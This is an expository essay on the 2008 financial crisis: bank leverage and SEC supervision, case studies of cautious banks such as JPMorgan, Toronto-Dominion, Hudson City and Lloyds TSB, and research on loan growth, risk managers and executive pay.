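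The change could still have raised leverage. If a broker-dealer holds $40 billion of securities and the rule prescribes a 6% haircut, the haircut is $2.4 billion. If the firm's own model puts the haircut at 3%, the same $2.4 billion is enough for $80 billion of securities. SEC staff told the GAO that the firms generally did not use the change this way. Macchiaroli added that the SEC had in effect required each broker-dealer to have at least $5 billion of capital before haircuts, and that their actual capital stayed fairly stable or rose. Officials at one participating firm said its haircuts fell, but thought market conditions and business opportunities had probably caused the rise in its leverage. All these people had some interest in defending the programme.

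The older leverage figures don't depend on their word.

| Assets divided by equity | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 24.7 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 18.7 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 21.6 | 22.1 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.9 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

A 12-to-1 limit cannot have applied to these firms as a whole, because every ratio in the table is well above 12. Lehman's leverage in 2007 was almost the same as in 1999, and Goldman's was much lower than in 1998. Leverage at Goldman, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch had also started to rise by the end of 2004, before the new programme began operating in 2005. Morgan Stanley fits the popular story best, since its 2007 ratio was the highest of the ten years, but its leverage had been climbing since 1999.

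So the rule change probably explains little of the rise in leverage. The SEC's supervision under the new programme is easier to criticize. The SEC expected each parent company to hold capital equal to at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, a measure in which safer assets count for less. A firm with leverage of 30 to 1 has capital of only about 3.3% of its assets, but it can meet the 10% standard if the average risk weight is a third or less. The SEC rejected a simple cap on leverage partly because a cap would treat all assets as equally risky and encourage firms to move assets off their balance sheets. Repo 105 suggests that the second concern was reasonable. But a risk-weighted standard requires too little capital if the weights are too low, and regulators later admitted that they had underestimated the risk of many mortgage securities.

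The SEC's inspector general found that the programme had failed to supervise the firms effectively, though the division running it disagreed. Lehman's case supports the inspector general's finding. When SEC staff learned in October 2007 that Lehman had exceeded its risk limit, they asked only whether the firm had reported the breach to the right people internally. Prince had wanted regulators to impose a restraint that no bank would choose alone, but the SEC failed to enforce even a limit that Lehman had set for itself.

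## What became of the cautious banks

Before 2007 a few large banks gave up business that their rivals took. Whether events vindicated them depends on the standard used, and this section uses three. A bank was right if the loans or securities it refused lost money for the firms that took them. It survived if it got through the crash independent and without a rescue. It ended ahead if its owners were better off ten years later than the owners of less careful rivals. All four banks in the table were right about at least one business that ruined other firms, but only two clearly ended ahead.

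| Annual profit, as each bank reported it | 2007 | 2008 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | $15.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $24.4 billion |
| Toronto-Dominion (years to October) | C$4.0 billion | C$3.8 billion | C$10.5 billion |
| Hudson City | $296 million | $446 million | Sold in 2015 |
| Lloyds TSB (before tax) | £4.0 billion | £0.8 billion | £5.3 billion, including HBOS |

### JPMorgan Chase: falling behind without knowing why

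JPMorgan helped invent the methods that later hurt its rivals. In the 1990s its bankers pooled the risk on hundreds of corporate loans, kept the first losses and paid insurers and other investors to take the next layer. At first they also kept the super-senior layer, but they later found buyers for some of it. Bill Winters, joint head of the investment bank from 2004 to 2009, described this in a 2012 interview for PBS Frontline's *The Financial Crisis*. He said the bank had asked itself whether it made sense to hold a large amount of any one risk, whatever the regulators allowed.

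JPMorgan looked at subprime mortgages but could not find a way to manage the risk, though its rivals apparently could. Every year, consultants compared the bank with its competitors. As Winters recalled, they would report, for example, that JPMorgan had made $100 million from securitized products and mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wouldn't buy, while the best firm had made $400 million. The best firm's figure would then rise to $600 million the next year and $1.2 billion the year after.

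These are round numbers from memory. If JPMorgan stayed at about $100 million a year, it fell behind the leader by $1.9 billion over the three years. Citigroup's CDO losses were nearly $30 billion. If joining in would have exposed JPMorgan to a loss of that size, staying out was the better choice as long as the chance of a crash was above about 6% (1.9 ÷ 30).

Nobody at JPMorgan could make that calculation at the time, because nobody there knew where the risk was going. "We didn't know what was going on," Winters said. He and his colleagues could see that UBS and Merrill Lynch were earning more, and assumed that those firms had found somebody to take the risk at a better price. It did not occur to them that the other banks were keeping it. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, asked why the bank was falling behind, and Winters told him that perhaps they were not clever enough, or not prepared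 to take the same risks. One or two people suggested doing a little business anyway and working out later where to sell the risk, but Winters said the bank refused.

This account is more believable than most because it is rather unflattering, though a former executive has reasons to describe his old firm as prudent. It also suggests that a bank can avoid a crash without predicting it. JPMorgan had a rule against holding risks it could not manage, and it mostly kept to the rule even while the evidence suggested that doing so was costing it money.

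JPMorgan was not cautious everywhere. In 2006 it expanded its CDO team, and salespeople complained that they had less to sell than their counterparts at Merrill Lynch. The bank later built a subprime CDO with the hedge fund Magnetar, and in 2011 it paid $153.6 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled the investors. Winters admitted that one trading desk had broken the bank's limits and lost a lot of money on subprime mortgages. He thought JPMorgan differed from other banks in that its mistakes were small enough for it to absorb.

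In 2008 JPMorgan had enough capital to buy two failing rivals. It took over Bear Stearns in the spring for $10 a share, with the Federal Reserve financing most of the assets JPMorgan did not want. In September the FDIC seized Washington Mutual and sold its banking business to JPMorgan for $1.9 billion. The purchase gave JPMorgan about $188 billion of deposits and a large branch network in California and Florida, where it had been weak. JPMorgan wrote down Washington Mutual's loans by roughly $30 billion at the time of the purchase to allow for heavy losses.

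JPMorgan had not allowed enough for lawsuits. In November 2013 the bank agreed to a $13 billion settlement with the Justice Department and other authorities over mortgage securities. It said that about 80% of the securities came from Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, which implies that about a fifth were its own. Dimon told shareholders in 2015 that the bank would not do something like the Bear Stearns deal again, but he did not say that about Washington Mutual.

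JPMorgan's owners still did well. The bank's shares rose from $48 at the end of 2006 to $86 at the end of 2016, while Citigroup's lost almost 90% of their value, adjusted for a reverse split in 2011. The gap is partly due to JPMorgan's caution before the crash and partly due to the bargains it bought during the crash. Those bargains depended on its earlier caution, since the authorities would hardly have sold Washington Mutual to a bank that was short of capital.

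Government help makes it harder to judge whether a bank would have survived on its own. JPMorgan took $25 billion of public capital in October 2008 and repaid it the following June. It probably didn't need the money to cover its own losses, since it was profitable in 2008, but like Goldman Sachs it benefited from the government's support of the financial system.

### Toronto-Dominion: a lesson from an earlier loss

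In 2005 Ed Clark, who ran Toronto-Dominion, one of Canada's largest banks, began to close its structured products business, which dealt in complicated securities and derivatives. Clark had a doctorate in economics, and after studying the products he concluded that he didn't understand them well enough to be responsible for them. Unlike Winters, he was closing an existing business that had staff and revenue.

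The financial effect of Toronto-Dominion's exit is hard to measure because the bank's other businesses were growing at the time, but a comparison with Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) gives some idea of what it avoided. CIBC made a profit of C$3.3 billion in 2007, not far below Toronto-Dominion's. In 2008, CIBC lost about C$2 billion after billions of dollars of losses on American mortgage securities and the insurance it had bought against them, while Toronto-Dominion made C$3.8 billion. The two banks had the same regulator and home market, so the difference between them is better evidence of the effect of their choices than a comparison with an American bank would be.

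Clark's caution followed the bank's loss in 2002, when it set aside C$2.9 billion for bad loans, many of them to telecommunications companies. The bank responded by moving away from corporate lending and towards branch banking.

Like JPMorgan, Toronto-Dominion used its strength to expand. It completed the purchase of Commerce Bancorp, a New Jersey bank with a large branch network, in March 2008, and bought more American banks as the crisis went on. By 2017 it had more branches in the United States than in Canada, and its profit was more than two and a half times its 2007 level.

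Of the four banks, Toronto-Dominion has the best claim to have been right, survived and ended ahead. But it was also very lucky. Canadian house prices dipped and recovered, and the Canadian government bought about C$69 billion of insured mortgages from lenders to keep them supplied with cash. If prices in Toronto had fallen as far as those in Florida, leaving structured products might not have been enough to protect the bank.

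### Hudson City: the wrong danger

In 2006, Hudson City, a large savings bank in New Jersey, closely followed the old model of mortgage lending. It lent to borrowers with good credit and large down payments, avoided subprime loans and option ARMs, and kept most of the loans it made.

The crash initially helped Hudson City. The bank specialized in large mortgages, and private securitization of these had stopped, so it had less competition for the best borrowers. It declined the government's offer of capital. Its assets grew from about $35 billion at the end of 2006 to $60 billion three years later, and its profit rose every year to a peak of $537 million in 2010. Judged only on the years to 2010, it is this section's clearest example of a bank that benefited from caution.

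Hudson City was vulnerable because it had funded its loans by borrowing some $30 billion for long periods at about 4%. Suppose a bank lends $100 million at 5.5% and borrows the same amount at 4%, earning $1.5 million a year before costs. If interest rates fall and its borrowers refinance at 4%, the bank earns nothing, because it still pays 4% on its own debt. American homeowners can usually repay a mortgage early without a penalty, but Hudson City would have owed a large penalty for repaying its own lenders early. Lenders could also demand early repayment of much of the debt, which they would want to do if rates rose. The bank therefore stood to lose if rates moved a long way in either direction.

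The Federal Reserve pushed interest rates down and kept them low to revive the economy after a crash that Hudson City had done nothing to cause. The Fed also bought mortgage securities, and Congress let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy larger loans than before, so Hudson City was competing with lenders that had government support. In 2011 it paid almost $2 billion to get out of part of its debt early and reported a loss of $736 million for the year. In August 2012 it agreed to sell itself to M&T Bank for about $3.7 billion, or a little over $7 a share, roughly half the price at the end of 2006. Regulators' concerns about M&T's money-laundering controls delayed the sale until November 2015.

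Hudson City's shareholders did much better than those of Countrywide or Washington Mutual, but they can't have felt vindicated. The bank had kept strict credit standards but had taken a large risk on the timing of repayments.

### Lloyds TSB: buying somebody else's defection

Lloyds TSB was known in Britain as a dull bank. It paid the same dividend, 34.2p a share, every year from 2002 to 2006. HBOS, formed in 2001 from the mortgage lender Halifax and the Bank of Scotland, was considered more exciting. It lent heavily to property developers and relied on money markets for much of its funding. HBOS made £5.7 billion before tax in 2006, compared with £4.2 billion at Lloyds TSB.

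HBOS could not keep funding itself after Lehman's bankruptcy, and three days later, on 18 September 2008, Lloyds TSB announced that it would buy HBOS. The combined bank would have about 28% of British mortgages. Competition authorities would normally have questioned such a share, but the government overrode them because it wanted HBOS saved. Lloyds TSB had the chance that a patient, careful bank is supposed to wait for. It could buy a bigger competitor cheaply and gain a market share it could never have won by lending.

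HBOS reported a loss before tax of almost £11 billion for 2008. The government put £17 billion into the two banks, most of it into HBOS, and ended up with about 43% of the merged group. The government sold its last shares in May 2017, when they were trading at around 70p, compared with about 280p for Lloyds TSB's shares the day before it announced the merger. The merged bank issued many new shares at low prices in 2009, so that comparison overstates the loss, but its original shareholders lost heavily by any measure.

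JPMorgan and Lloyds TSB both bought troubled banks, with opposite results. JPMorgan's targets were much smaller than JPMorgan itself. Washington Mutual had around $300 billion of assets, while JPMorgan had well over $1 trillion. HBOS was bigger than Lloyds TSB. JPMorgan also bought on better terms. The Federal Reserve took on most of the risk of Bear Stearns's worst assets, and JPMorgan left Washington Mutual's shareholders and bondholders with the bankrupt parent company. Lloyds TSB used its own shares to buy all of HBOS, including HBOS's debts as well as its loans, and had a few days to examine them.

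Lloyds TSB had held back from commercial property lending, but it took on a large amount of it in one purchase when it bought HBOS. A bank that has declined a certain kind of loan for years may have little experience in valuing it. Like Bank of America's purchase of Countrywide, the deal shows how easily a bank with capital to spend after a crash can waste that advantage.

### What caution looked like in good years

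Four examples can be found to support almost any claim, and these four banks were chosen after their outcomes were known. Economists have tried to get better evidence by grouping large numbers of banks by what they did before a crash and comparing how the groups fared.

Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016), in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, studied four decades of data, beginning in the early 1970s, on 664 listed American banks with at least $2 billion of assets in 2013 dollars. They ranked the banks by loan growth over the previous three years and compared the top quarter of banks with the bottom quarter.

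At the end of the growth period, the fast growers looked better than the slow growers by the measures outsiders usually check. They earned more on their assets and set aside less for bad loans. Three years later, they earned less than the slow growers, by about a fifth of the average bank's return on assets, and set aside more for bad loans.

Part of this pattern is probably mechanical. For example, a bank might have $100 million of loans, of which $1 million goes bad each year. If it adds $50 million of weaker loans, its loss rate first drops from 1% to about 0.7%, because it has more loans and few of the new ones go bad in their first months. By the third year, 5% of the newer loans are going bad annually, which adds $2.5 million to yearly losses and brings the loss rate to 2.3%. A slower rival with a steady 1% would have looked like the worse lender at first. JPMorgan's managers were in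 the slower rival's position when the consultants showed them what other firms were earning.

Stock-market investors do not seem to have recognized the fast growers' extra risk. Over the three years after the ranking, the fast growers' shares did worse than the slow growers' by more than 12 percentage points in total, after adjustment for the returns on comparable shares. If investors had recognized the risk, they would have marked the shares down earlier and this gap would not have appeared. Professional analysts were also too optimistic about the fast growers.

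The performance gap remained when the economists left out recession years, so the fast growers were not simply unlucky with the timing of a recession. The gap came from growth in loans, and banks that expanded their other assets quickly did not underperform afterwards. It did not come mainly from buying other banks either, since the fast growers had made most of the loans that went bad themselves.

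Fahlenbrach and colleagues conclude that bankers themselves failed to appreciate the risk, because a bank that knew its new loans were worse would have reserved more against them. The accounting rules of the time weaken this inference, since they let banks reserve mainly for losses that were already probable, whatever the bankers expected. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also concede that loan officers may have hidden the risk from their superiors, or that executives may have hidden it from everyone else to improve short-run results.

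The 12-point gap also does not settle whether growing quickly was a mistake for shareholders, because the comparison starts after the growth has happened. A shareholder who bought before the boom might have gained more than 12 points during it, and one who sold at the end of the growth period avoided the fall. The result does mean that an investor who bought a fast-growing bank because of its recent figures usually regretted it.

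Some forms of caution were not costly during the boom. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the largest American bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks) and built an index of how much power each gave its risk managers. Between 1995 and 2010, companies that scored higher later earned more on their assets, and outside the crisis years their shares performed no differently from others'. That is somewhat reassuring for a chief executive who fears that shareholders will punish restraint, though turning away profitable customers is a bigger sacrifice than hiring a powerful risk officer.

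### Which banks did better in the crash

Beltratti and Stulz's *The credit crisis around the globe* (2012) compared the share returns of large banks in many countries from July 2007 to December 2008. The sample was 98 banks that each had more than $50 billion of assets at the end of 2006, according to an article by Todesco for Bocconi University, where Beltratti teaches. The better performers had less leverage. The evidence also suggested that short-term borrowing from the markets had made banks fragile, as it did Lehman. Beltratti and Stulz report in a summary of their working paper that banks with more capital and more of their funding from deposits had significantly higher returns in the crash.

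The banks that shareholders had liked best in 2006 tended to do worst in the crisis, and the American data show the same reversal. One would expect this if some of the profits of 2006 were payment for risks that had not yet caused losses.

Todesco reports in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis* that large banks with shareholder-friendly boards did worse, although many reformers had seen such boards as the remedy for reckless banks. In the earlier example of two banks with identical assets, high leverage was good for shareholders on average even when the chance of a crash was one in five, so a board that served them faithfully would have chosen it. A board that wants a cautious bank may therefore have to disappoint its shareholders for a few years. Todesco's finding is a correlation among 98 banks, however, and shareholder-friendly boards may simply have been more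 common in places where the crisis hit harder.

Risk managers seem to have made more difference than friendly boards. Ellul and Yerramilli built their index from company filings. An early version of the paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), lists what went into it:

- whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive;
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid people in the company;
- how that pay compared with the chief executive's;
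- whether any outside director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking;
- whether that committee met more often than the average.

Many risk managers in the study had little standing. The chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases, counting each company once per year. In about three-quarters of cases, no outside director on the risk committee had any banking experience.

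Companies with a high score in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, earned more on their assets, and had higher share returns. They also had less tail risk, measured as the average fall in a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

The results for profit and share returns are fragile. Neither was statistically significant in the 2010 version, which used 74 companies and only the 2006 score. The results for bad loans and the risk of large falls in share price held in both versions, which is consistent with a risk manager's job of preventing large losses. The 2010 version also found that companies with strong controls held fewer private-label mortgage securities during the crisis.

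It remains uncertain whether the risk managers caused any of this. Cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans, in which case giving Countrywide's chief risk officer a grander title and a bigger salary would have achieved little. Ellul and Yerramilli ran several tests and think changes in a company's appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result, but they accept that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

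The sample also leaves out Lehman and the other independent investment banks, which were not bank holding companies before the crisis, so the results may not hold for firms like these, which depended heavily on overnight borrowing.

### Did banks learn from the last crisis?

Toronto-Dominion changed course after losing money in 2002. If most banks did that, recklessness would correct itself, because the banks that survived each crisis would be more careful afterward.

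*This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) tested whether banks learn from bad experiences, using the crisis of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. If banks do learn, the worst performers in 1998 should have done relatively well in the next crisis. The paper covers 347 listed American financial firms that existed in both 1998 and 2006. It compares each firm's return between July 2007 and the end of 2008 with how far its shares fell from the start of August 1998 to their lowest point that year, which was 26% on average.

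Banks whose shares fell further in 1998 also tended to lose more in the later crisis. Each extra percentage point lost in 1998 went with a further loss of about 0.66 points a year, so a bank whose shares had fallen by 36% instead of 26% tended to lose an extra 6.6 percentage points a year. A typical difference in 1998 performance went with about as large a difference in crisis losses as a typical difference in leverage did.

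The banks that did worst in 1998 were also more likely to fail. By the end of 2009, 26 of the 347 firms (7.5%) had failed, counting those that sold themselves for less than their market price, such as Bear Stearns (a 67% discount) and Countrywide (8%). A bank that had done worse than average in 1998 by a typical margin was about five percentage points more likely to fail.

The economists checked whether the same link appeared between share returns in other periods, and it did not. Returns over a similar stretch of 1997, when there was no American banking crisis, did not predict returns in 2007 and 2008, and losses in 1998 did not predict returns in the calm period from mid-2005 to the end of 2006. The link did not depend on the same chief executive still being in charge, and it was concentrated among the larger half of the banks in the sample.

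Fifty-one firms were in the worst-performing third in both crises. Their assets grew about 70% faster than other firms' in the three years before 2007, and about 45% faster in the three years before 1998. Their leverage was roughly 30% higher. Short-term debt made up 18% of their liabilities in 2006, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. These firms had the same habits in 1997, so the SEC's 2004 rule change cannot have created those habits, which is further reason to doubt that it caused much of the trouble.

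The persistence is real but easy to exaggerate. If the two crises had been unrelated, about 39 of the 347 firms would have landed in the bottom third both times (a third of a third). The actual number was about 12 higher, or 44% of the firms that were in the bottom third in 1998. Most of the effect came from the worst performers. The fifth of firms that suffered most in 1998 did 23 percentage points worse in the later crisis than the fifth that suffered least, but there was no clear difference among the groups in between.

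Ellul and Yerramilli found something similar inside the companies. Risk managers gained standing across the industry after 1999, but no faster at the companies with the largest falls in 1998, which continued to have weaker controls than the others. Dick Fuld, who ran Lehman through both crises, said in March 2008, six months before it went bankrupt, that the firm had learned a great deal from the first crisis.

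Fahlenbrach and colleagues' work on loan growth complicates this picture. They found that many banks were among the fastest growers at some times and among the slowest at others, which they consider inconsistent with lasting differences in business model or incentives. The two results are compatible if a small group of large banks stays unusually exposed to a market panic, while ordinary banks grow their loans faster or slower as their optimism changes. A regulator would respond differently to each group. A list of the banks that suffered most in the last crisis would help find the first group but miss much of the second.

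A bank that keeps a risky business model is not necessarily being foolish, either. As the economists point out, it might expect its shareholders to gain more from the good years than they lose in the bad ones. A shareholder who collected generous dividends and sold some shares between 1999 and 2006 could have come out ahead.

### Who counts as cautious?

People usually call a bank cautious because it did well in 2008, and then cite its results as proof that caution works. Winters did something similar in 2012 when he said that firms which judged risk for themselves mostly survived, while those that relied on the capital rules went bust "almost without exception". He may be right, but he already knew which firms had gone bust when he sorted them.

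The studies largely avoid this by measuring leverage, loan growth or risk controls before the crash, but they cannot avoid it completely. Fahlenbrach and colleagues warn that nobody has a good way to measure how risky a bank's assets looked beforehand, so some banks may have learned from 1998, moved into assets that seemed safer, and found in 2007 that they weren't. The super-senior layers of CDOs are an obvious candidate for such assets. Banks and rating agencies treated them as almost free of risk, so a bank that sold risky corporate loans to buy them could honestly have described itself as more careful than before.

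A bank that tightened its standards in 2002, lost customers for five years and then sold itself to a faster-growing rival would not appear on any list of cautious survivors. Neither would a chief executive whose board replaced him in 2005 for falling behind. Studies limited to firms that existed in both 1998 and 2006, or to the largest firms in 2007, leave out many such cases. They are therefore better evidence of how much caution benefited the banks that could sustain it than of how many banks could.

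The other difficulty is that hardly any bank was cautious about everything, and even Citigroup was cautious about option ARMs. JPMorgan avoided most of the subprime business, but in 2012 traders in its investment office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. Hudson City took almost no risk with its borrowers but a large risk with interest rates. Lloyds TSB lent conservatively but was much less careful about what it sold. By the end of 2017, the group formed by its merger with HBOS had set aside more than £18 billion to compensate both banks' customers for payment protection insurance that they often did not need or could not use. Toronto-Dominion left structured products in 2005, but in 2024 it pleaded guilty in the United States to charges arising from its weak controls against money laundering.

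It is usually more accurate to call a decision cautious than to call a bank cautious. Clark's exit from structured products and JPMorgan's refusal to hold subprime risk it couldn't manage were decisions that other banks could have copied, and both paid off. Whether the whole bank came out ahead depended on its other decisions and, to a large extent, on government action. Low interest rates after the crash hurt Hudson City. Federal support made Bear Stearns worth buying, and the British government overrode competition authorities that might have stopped a purchase by Lloyds TSB. Banks that had stayed out of trouble also paid higher deposit-insurance charges to cover the cost of those that had not.

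Winters regretted saying nothing publicly when he saw other firms sell products that he thought their customers misunderstood. He had kept quiet because he wasn't confident that he was right. JPMorgan's caution protected the bank itself, but it did not slow the firms that were earning more or reduce the risk to their borrowers, lenders and investors.

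## Did the bankers know the risk, and did their pay reward it?

Winters could not tell whether his rivals were being reckless or had found something JPMorgan had missed. Economists still disagree about whether the people who ran the mortgage business knew how dangerous it was.

On the incentive view, bankers knew enough about the risk and went ahead because they would keep the gains while others took most of the losses. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) gives a version of this view, in which financial firms used private-label securitization to exploit, for short-term gain, what borrowers and investors could not see. On the shared-error view, bankers believed, like most home buyers and investors, that house prices would not fall far. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, call the two explanations "inside job" and "bubble", and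 argue for the bubble explanation.

The explanations lead one to expect different things.

| | If bankers saw the danger | If they shared the error |
|---|---|---|
| Their own money | They avoided buying houses and sold their bank shares early | They bought houses and kept many of their shares |
| Their published analysis | It played down what falling prices would do | It treated a large fall in prices as unlikely |
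| Their firms' holdings | They sold the risky securities and kept few | They kept many and lost heavily |
| Pay across banks | Banks that rewarded short-term results did worse | Pay made little difference |

### What bankers did with their own houses

People who worked in mortgages have a reason to say now that they didn't see the crash coming, so Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked at what such people did with their own homes. They took names from the registration list of a large securitization conference in Las Vegas at the start of 2006, and used public property records to trace the homes of 400 mid-level managers in securitization. The sample included staff from Washington Mutual, Citigroup, Lehman and Countrywide.

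The economists compared them with 400 lawyers who did not work in real estate and 400 equity analysts who did not cover homebuilders. The equity analysts are the more useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and also received large bonuses during the boom.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Securitization staff | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
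| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

After adjustment for age and number of homes already owned, securitization staff made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than equity analysts did. The gap with the lawyers was smaller and could be due to chance. In 2004 and 2005, the gap with the equity analysts was wider in Southern California than in New York, where home prices rose and fell much less.

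Cheng and colleagues also compared what people earned by trading homes from 2000 to 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned at the start. On average, all three groups would have done better not to trade. Securitization staff did 2.7 percentage points worse than the equity analysts. Within the securitization group, those who sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those who bought them. This counts against the incentive view, since the sellers should have known best what was in the securities.

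The study's data don't show whether people had hedged in other ways, such as by betting against homebuilders' shares, although such hedges are expensive and unreliable. The study also covers mid-level staff rather than chief executives, and their homes were not the kind that subprime borrowers bought. A trader might have expected house prices in general to keep rising and still known that many of the loans he was packaging broke the lender's own rules. While prices rose, that knowledge would not have worried him much, because a borrower in trouble could sell or refinance. So although the study is good evidence that these people did not expect a housing crash, it is weak evidence of what they knew about the loans.

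### What the analysts wrote

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, divide the growth in foreclosures into two parts. If *f* is foreclosures, *p* is house prices and *t* is time, then

d*f*/d*t* = d*f*/d*p* × d*p*/d*t*

The first term on the right is how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices, and the second is how those prices move. A bank that got only the second term wrong understood the loans but misjudged the housing market, while an error in the first means the bank did not understand the loans.

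To test whether banks could have known the first term, the economists estimated models of default using only data up to 2004, then added the house prices that followed. In Massachusetts, a model based on 2000 to 2004 accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who had bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63% among those who bought in 2005. That is fairly good for a model built on years in which prices only rose. A model based on 1990 to 2004, which included an earlier fall in prices, accounted for only a third of the foreclosures among the 2005 buyers. An analyst in 2005 could therefore have worked out that falling prices would bring many more foreclosures, but would probably have underestimated how many.

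Some analysts did better than that. Gerardi and colleagues read reports that five large banks published between 2004 and 2006. In one, from August 2005, analysts estimated that a typical pool of subprime loans would lose 17% in a "meltdown" in which house prices fell by 5%. When Gerardi and colleagues were writing, market prices implied a loss of 18.3%. But the analysts gave the meltdown only a 5% probability. They gave a 50% probability to house prices rising by 5%, and a 15% probability to a rise of 11%.

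The analysts estimated the size of the meltdown's losses almost correctly but put its probability far too low. At a probability of 5%, the meltdown added only 0.85 percentage points to the pool's expected loss (0.05 × 17). At 50%, it would have added 8.5 points, and few investors would have bought the lower layers at the prices of the time.

The report apparently came from Lehman Brothers. According to a passage quoted by Econlib (2013), Lehman's analysts estimated a loss of 17.1% in a meltdown and 11.1% in a milder "pessimistic" case.

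Other banks' reports were optimistic too. One described the subprime borrower as "Classic Middle America", and another said the lenders were now strong enough to survive a difficult period. Investors seem to have agreed, since the cost of insuring the lower-rated subprime securities did not change during 2006, even though house prices were falling by the autumn.

These analysts worked for banks that sold mortgage securities, so they had a reason to publish reassuring probabilities. However, an analyst trying to hide the danger would probably not have published a loss of 17%, and the home purchases suggest that people in the business really were optimistic. Their optimism may still have been careless. Economists were openly arguing in 2005 about whether houses were overpriced, and a bank that put the chance of a fall at 5% took one side without much evidence from past downturns. Gerardi and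 colleagues take no position on whether the fall was predictable.

### Insiders who lost money

Foote and colleagues found that, of the borrowers who lost their homes from 2007 to 2010, 84% had the same mortgage payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan, and only 12% had a higher one. This counts against the usual story of an inside job, in which lenders sold people mortgages that were bound to fail because a low starting rate jumped after two years. If the jump had caused the failures, borrowers should have begun to miss payments when it came.

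The 2/28 loans, the kind New Century mostly made, show the same thing. The interest rate on loans made in January 2005 rose from 7.5% to 11.4% after two years, with no visible rise in missed payments. The rate on loans made in January 2007 did not rise after two years, but those loans performed worst. The most likely reason is that the 2005 borrowers had time to build some equity while house prices were rising, and the 2007 borrowers did not.

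The economists also note that banks and other intermediaries had kept large amounts of mortgage risk. Their losses, rather than those of the outsiders they supposedly cheated, nearly brought down the financial system in 2008. The biggest winners, including the hedge fund managers John Paulson and Michael Burry, had little or no earlier experience with mortgages. Citigroup fits this argument if one accepts Prince's account that managers thought its super-senior layers could not lose money.

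But a bank can lose billions on securities after the people who created them have collected their bonuses. The losses show that the banks as companies did not plan to pass them all on. Judging what individuals stood to gain requires looking at the pay they took home.

### What the executives took home

After the crash, several commentators argued that pay could not have caused it, because the executives had lost so much themselves. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, and Richard Fuld of Lehman each lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from their shares' peak price.

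In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) replied that the calculation left out what the executives had already cashed in. They used company filings to add up what the top five executives at each firm received, excluding salaries, from 2000 to 2008.

| Top five executives, $ million (2009 dollars) | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
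| Shares left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money, but the executives made large gains overall. Neither firm's pay arrangements required them to return any bonuses. Lehman's directors cited the firm's "strong risk controls" as one reason for the bonuses they awarded for 2007, the year in which Lehman broke its own risk limit and then raised it.

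Both firms made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay, but this limited their ability to cash out less than one might expect. Suppose an executive receives shares worth $10 million every year and the price stays the same. After five years he has $50 million locked up, but he can sell $10 million every year. He therefore gains a lot from a high share price this year, and if he has sold every share he can, a collapse can cost him no more than the last five years' awards. Most of these executives had served long enough to be able to sell shares every year. Lehman also granted options that its executives could usually exercise within about a year if the share price rose far enough.

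None of this means that the executives expected a collapse. By January 2008, at least 4.6 million of Fuld's shares had vested, worth about $286 million at the price at the start of that year. He sold none of his shares before the bankruptcy, then sold nearly 3 million at about 20 cents each on the day Lehman filed. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, and that the payments do not prove that pay influenced their decisions.

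An executive can have reason to take a bad risk even if he thinks it will probably turn out well. Suppose a strategy brings him an extra $10 million a year but would cost him $60 million in a crash. It also earns the firm's owners and lenders an extra $200 million a year but would cost them $5 billion in a crash.

- He gains on average if the yearly chance of a crash is below about 17% (10 ÷ 60).
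- They gain on average only if it is below 4% (200 ÷ 5,000).

His pay changes the decision only if he puts the chance between 4% and 17%. At 10%, for example, it gives him a reason to go ahead with something that is bad for the firm. If he thinks the chance is 1%, he would go ahead even if his pay matched the firm's interests perfectly. The studies of home purchases and analysts' reports suggest that many people in the business would have given a low figure.

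### Would better pay have helped?

In their 2011 article *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had more at stake in the share price did no better in the crisis than other banks, and may have done worse. If pay drove the risk-taking, those banks should have done better. Banks that paid more in options or cash bonuses did not do worse. The chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crash, and they lost heavily.

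This only partly conflicts with the findings on Bear Stearns and Lehman, because executives can routinely sell some shares every year without rushing to sell before a crash. The Bear Stearns and Lehman study also covers only two firms, both famous for collapsing, so a comparison across many banks is better evidence on whether pay explains why some banks did worse than others.

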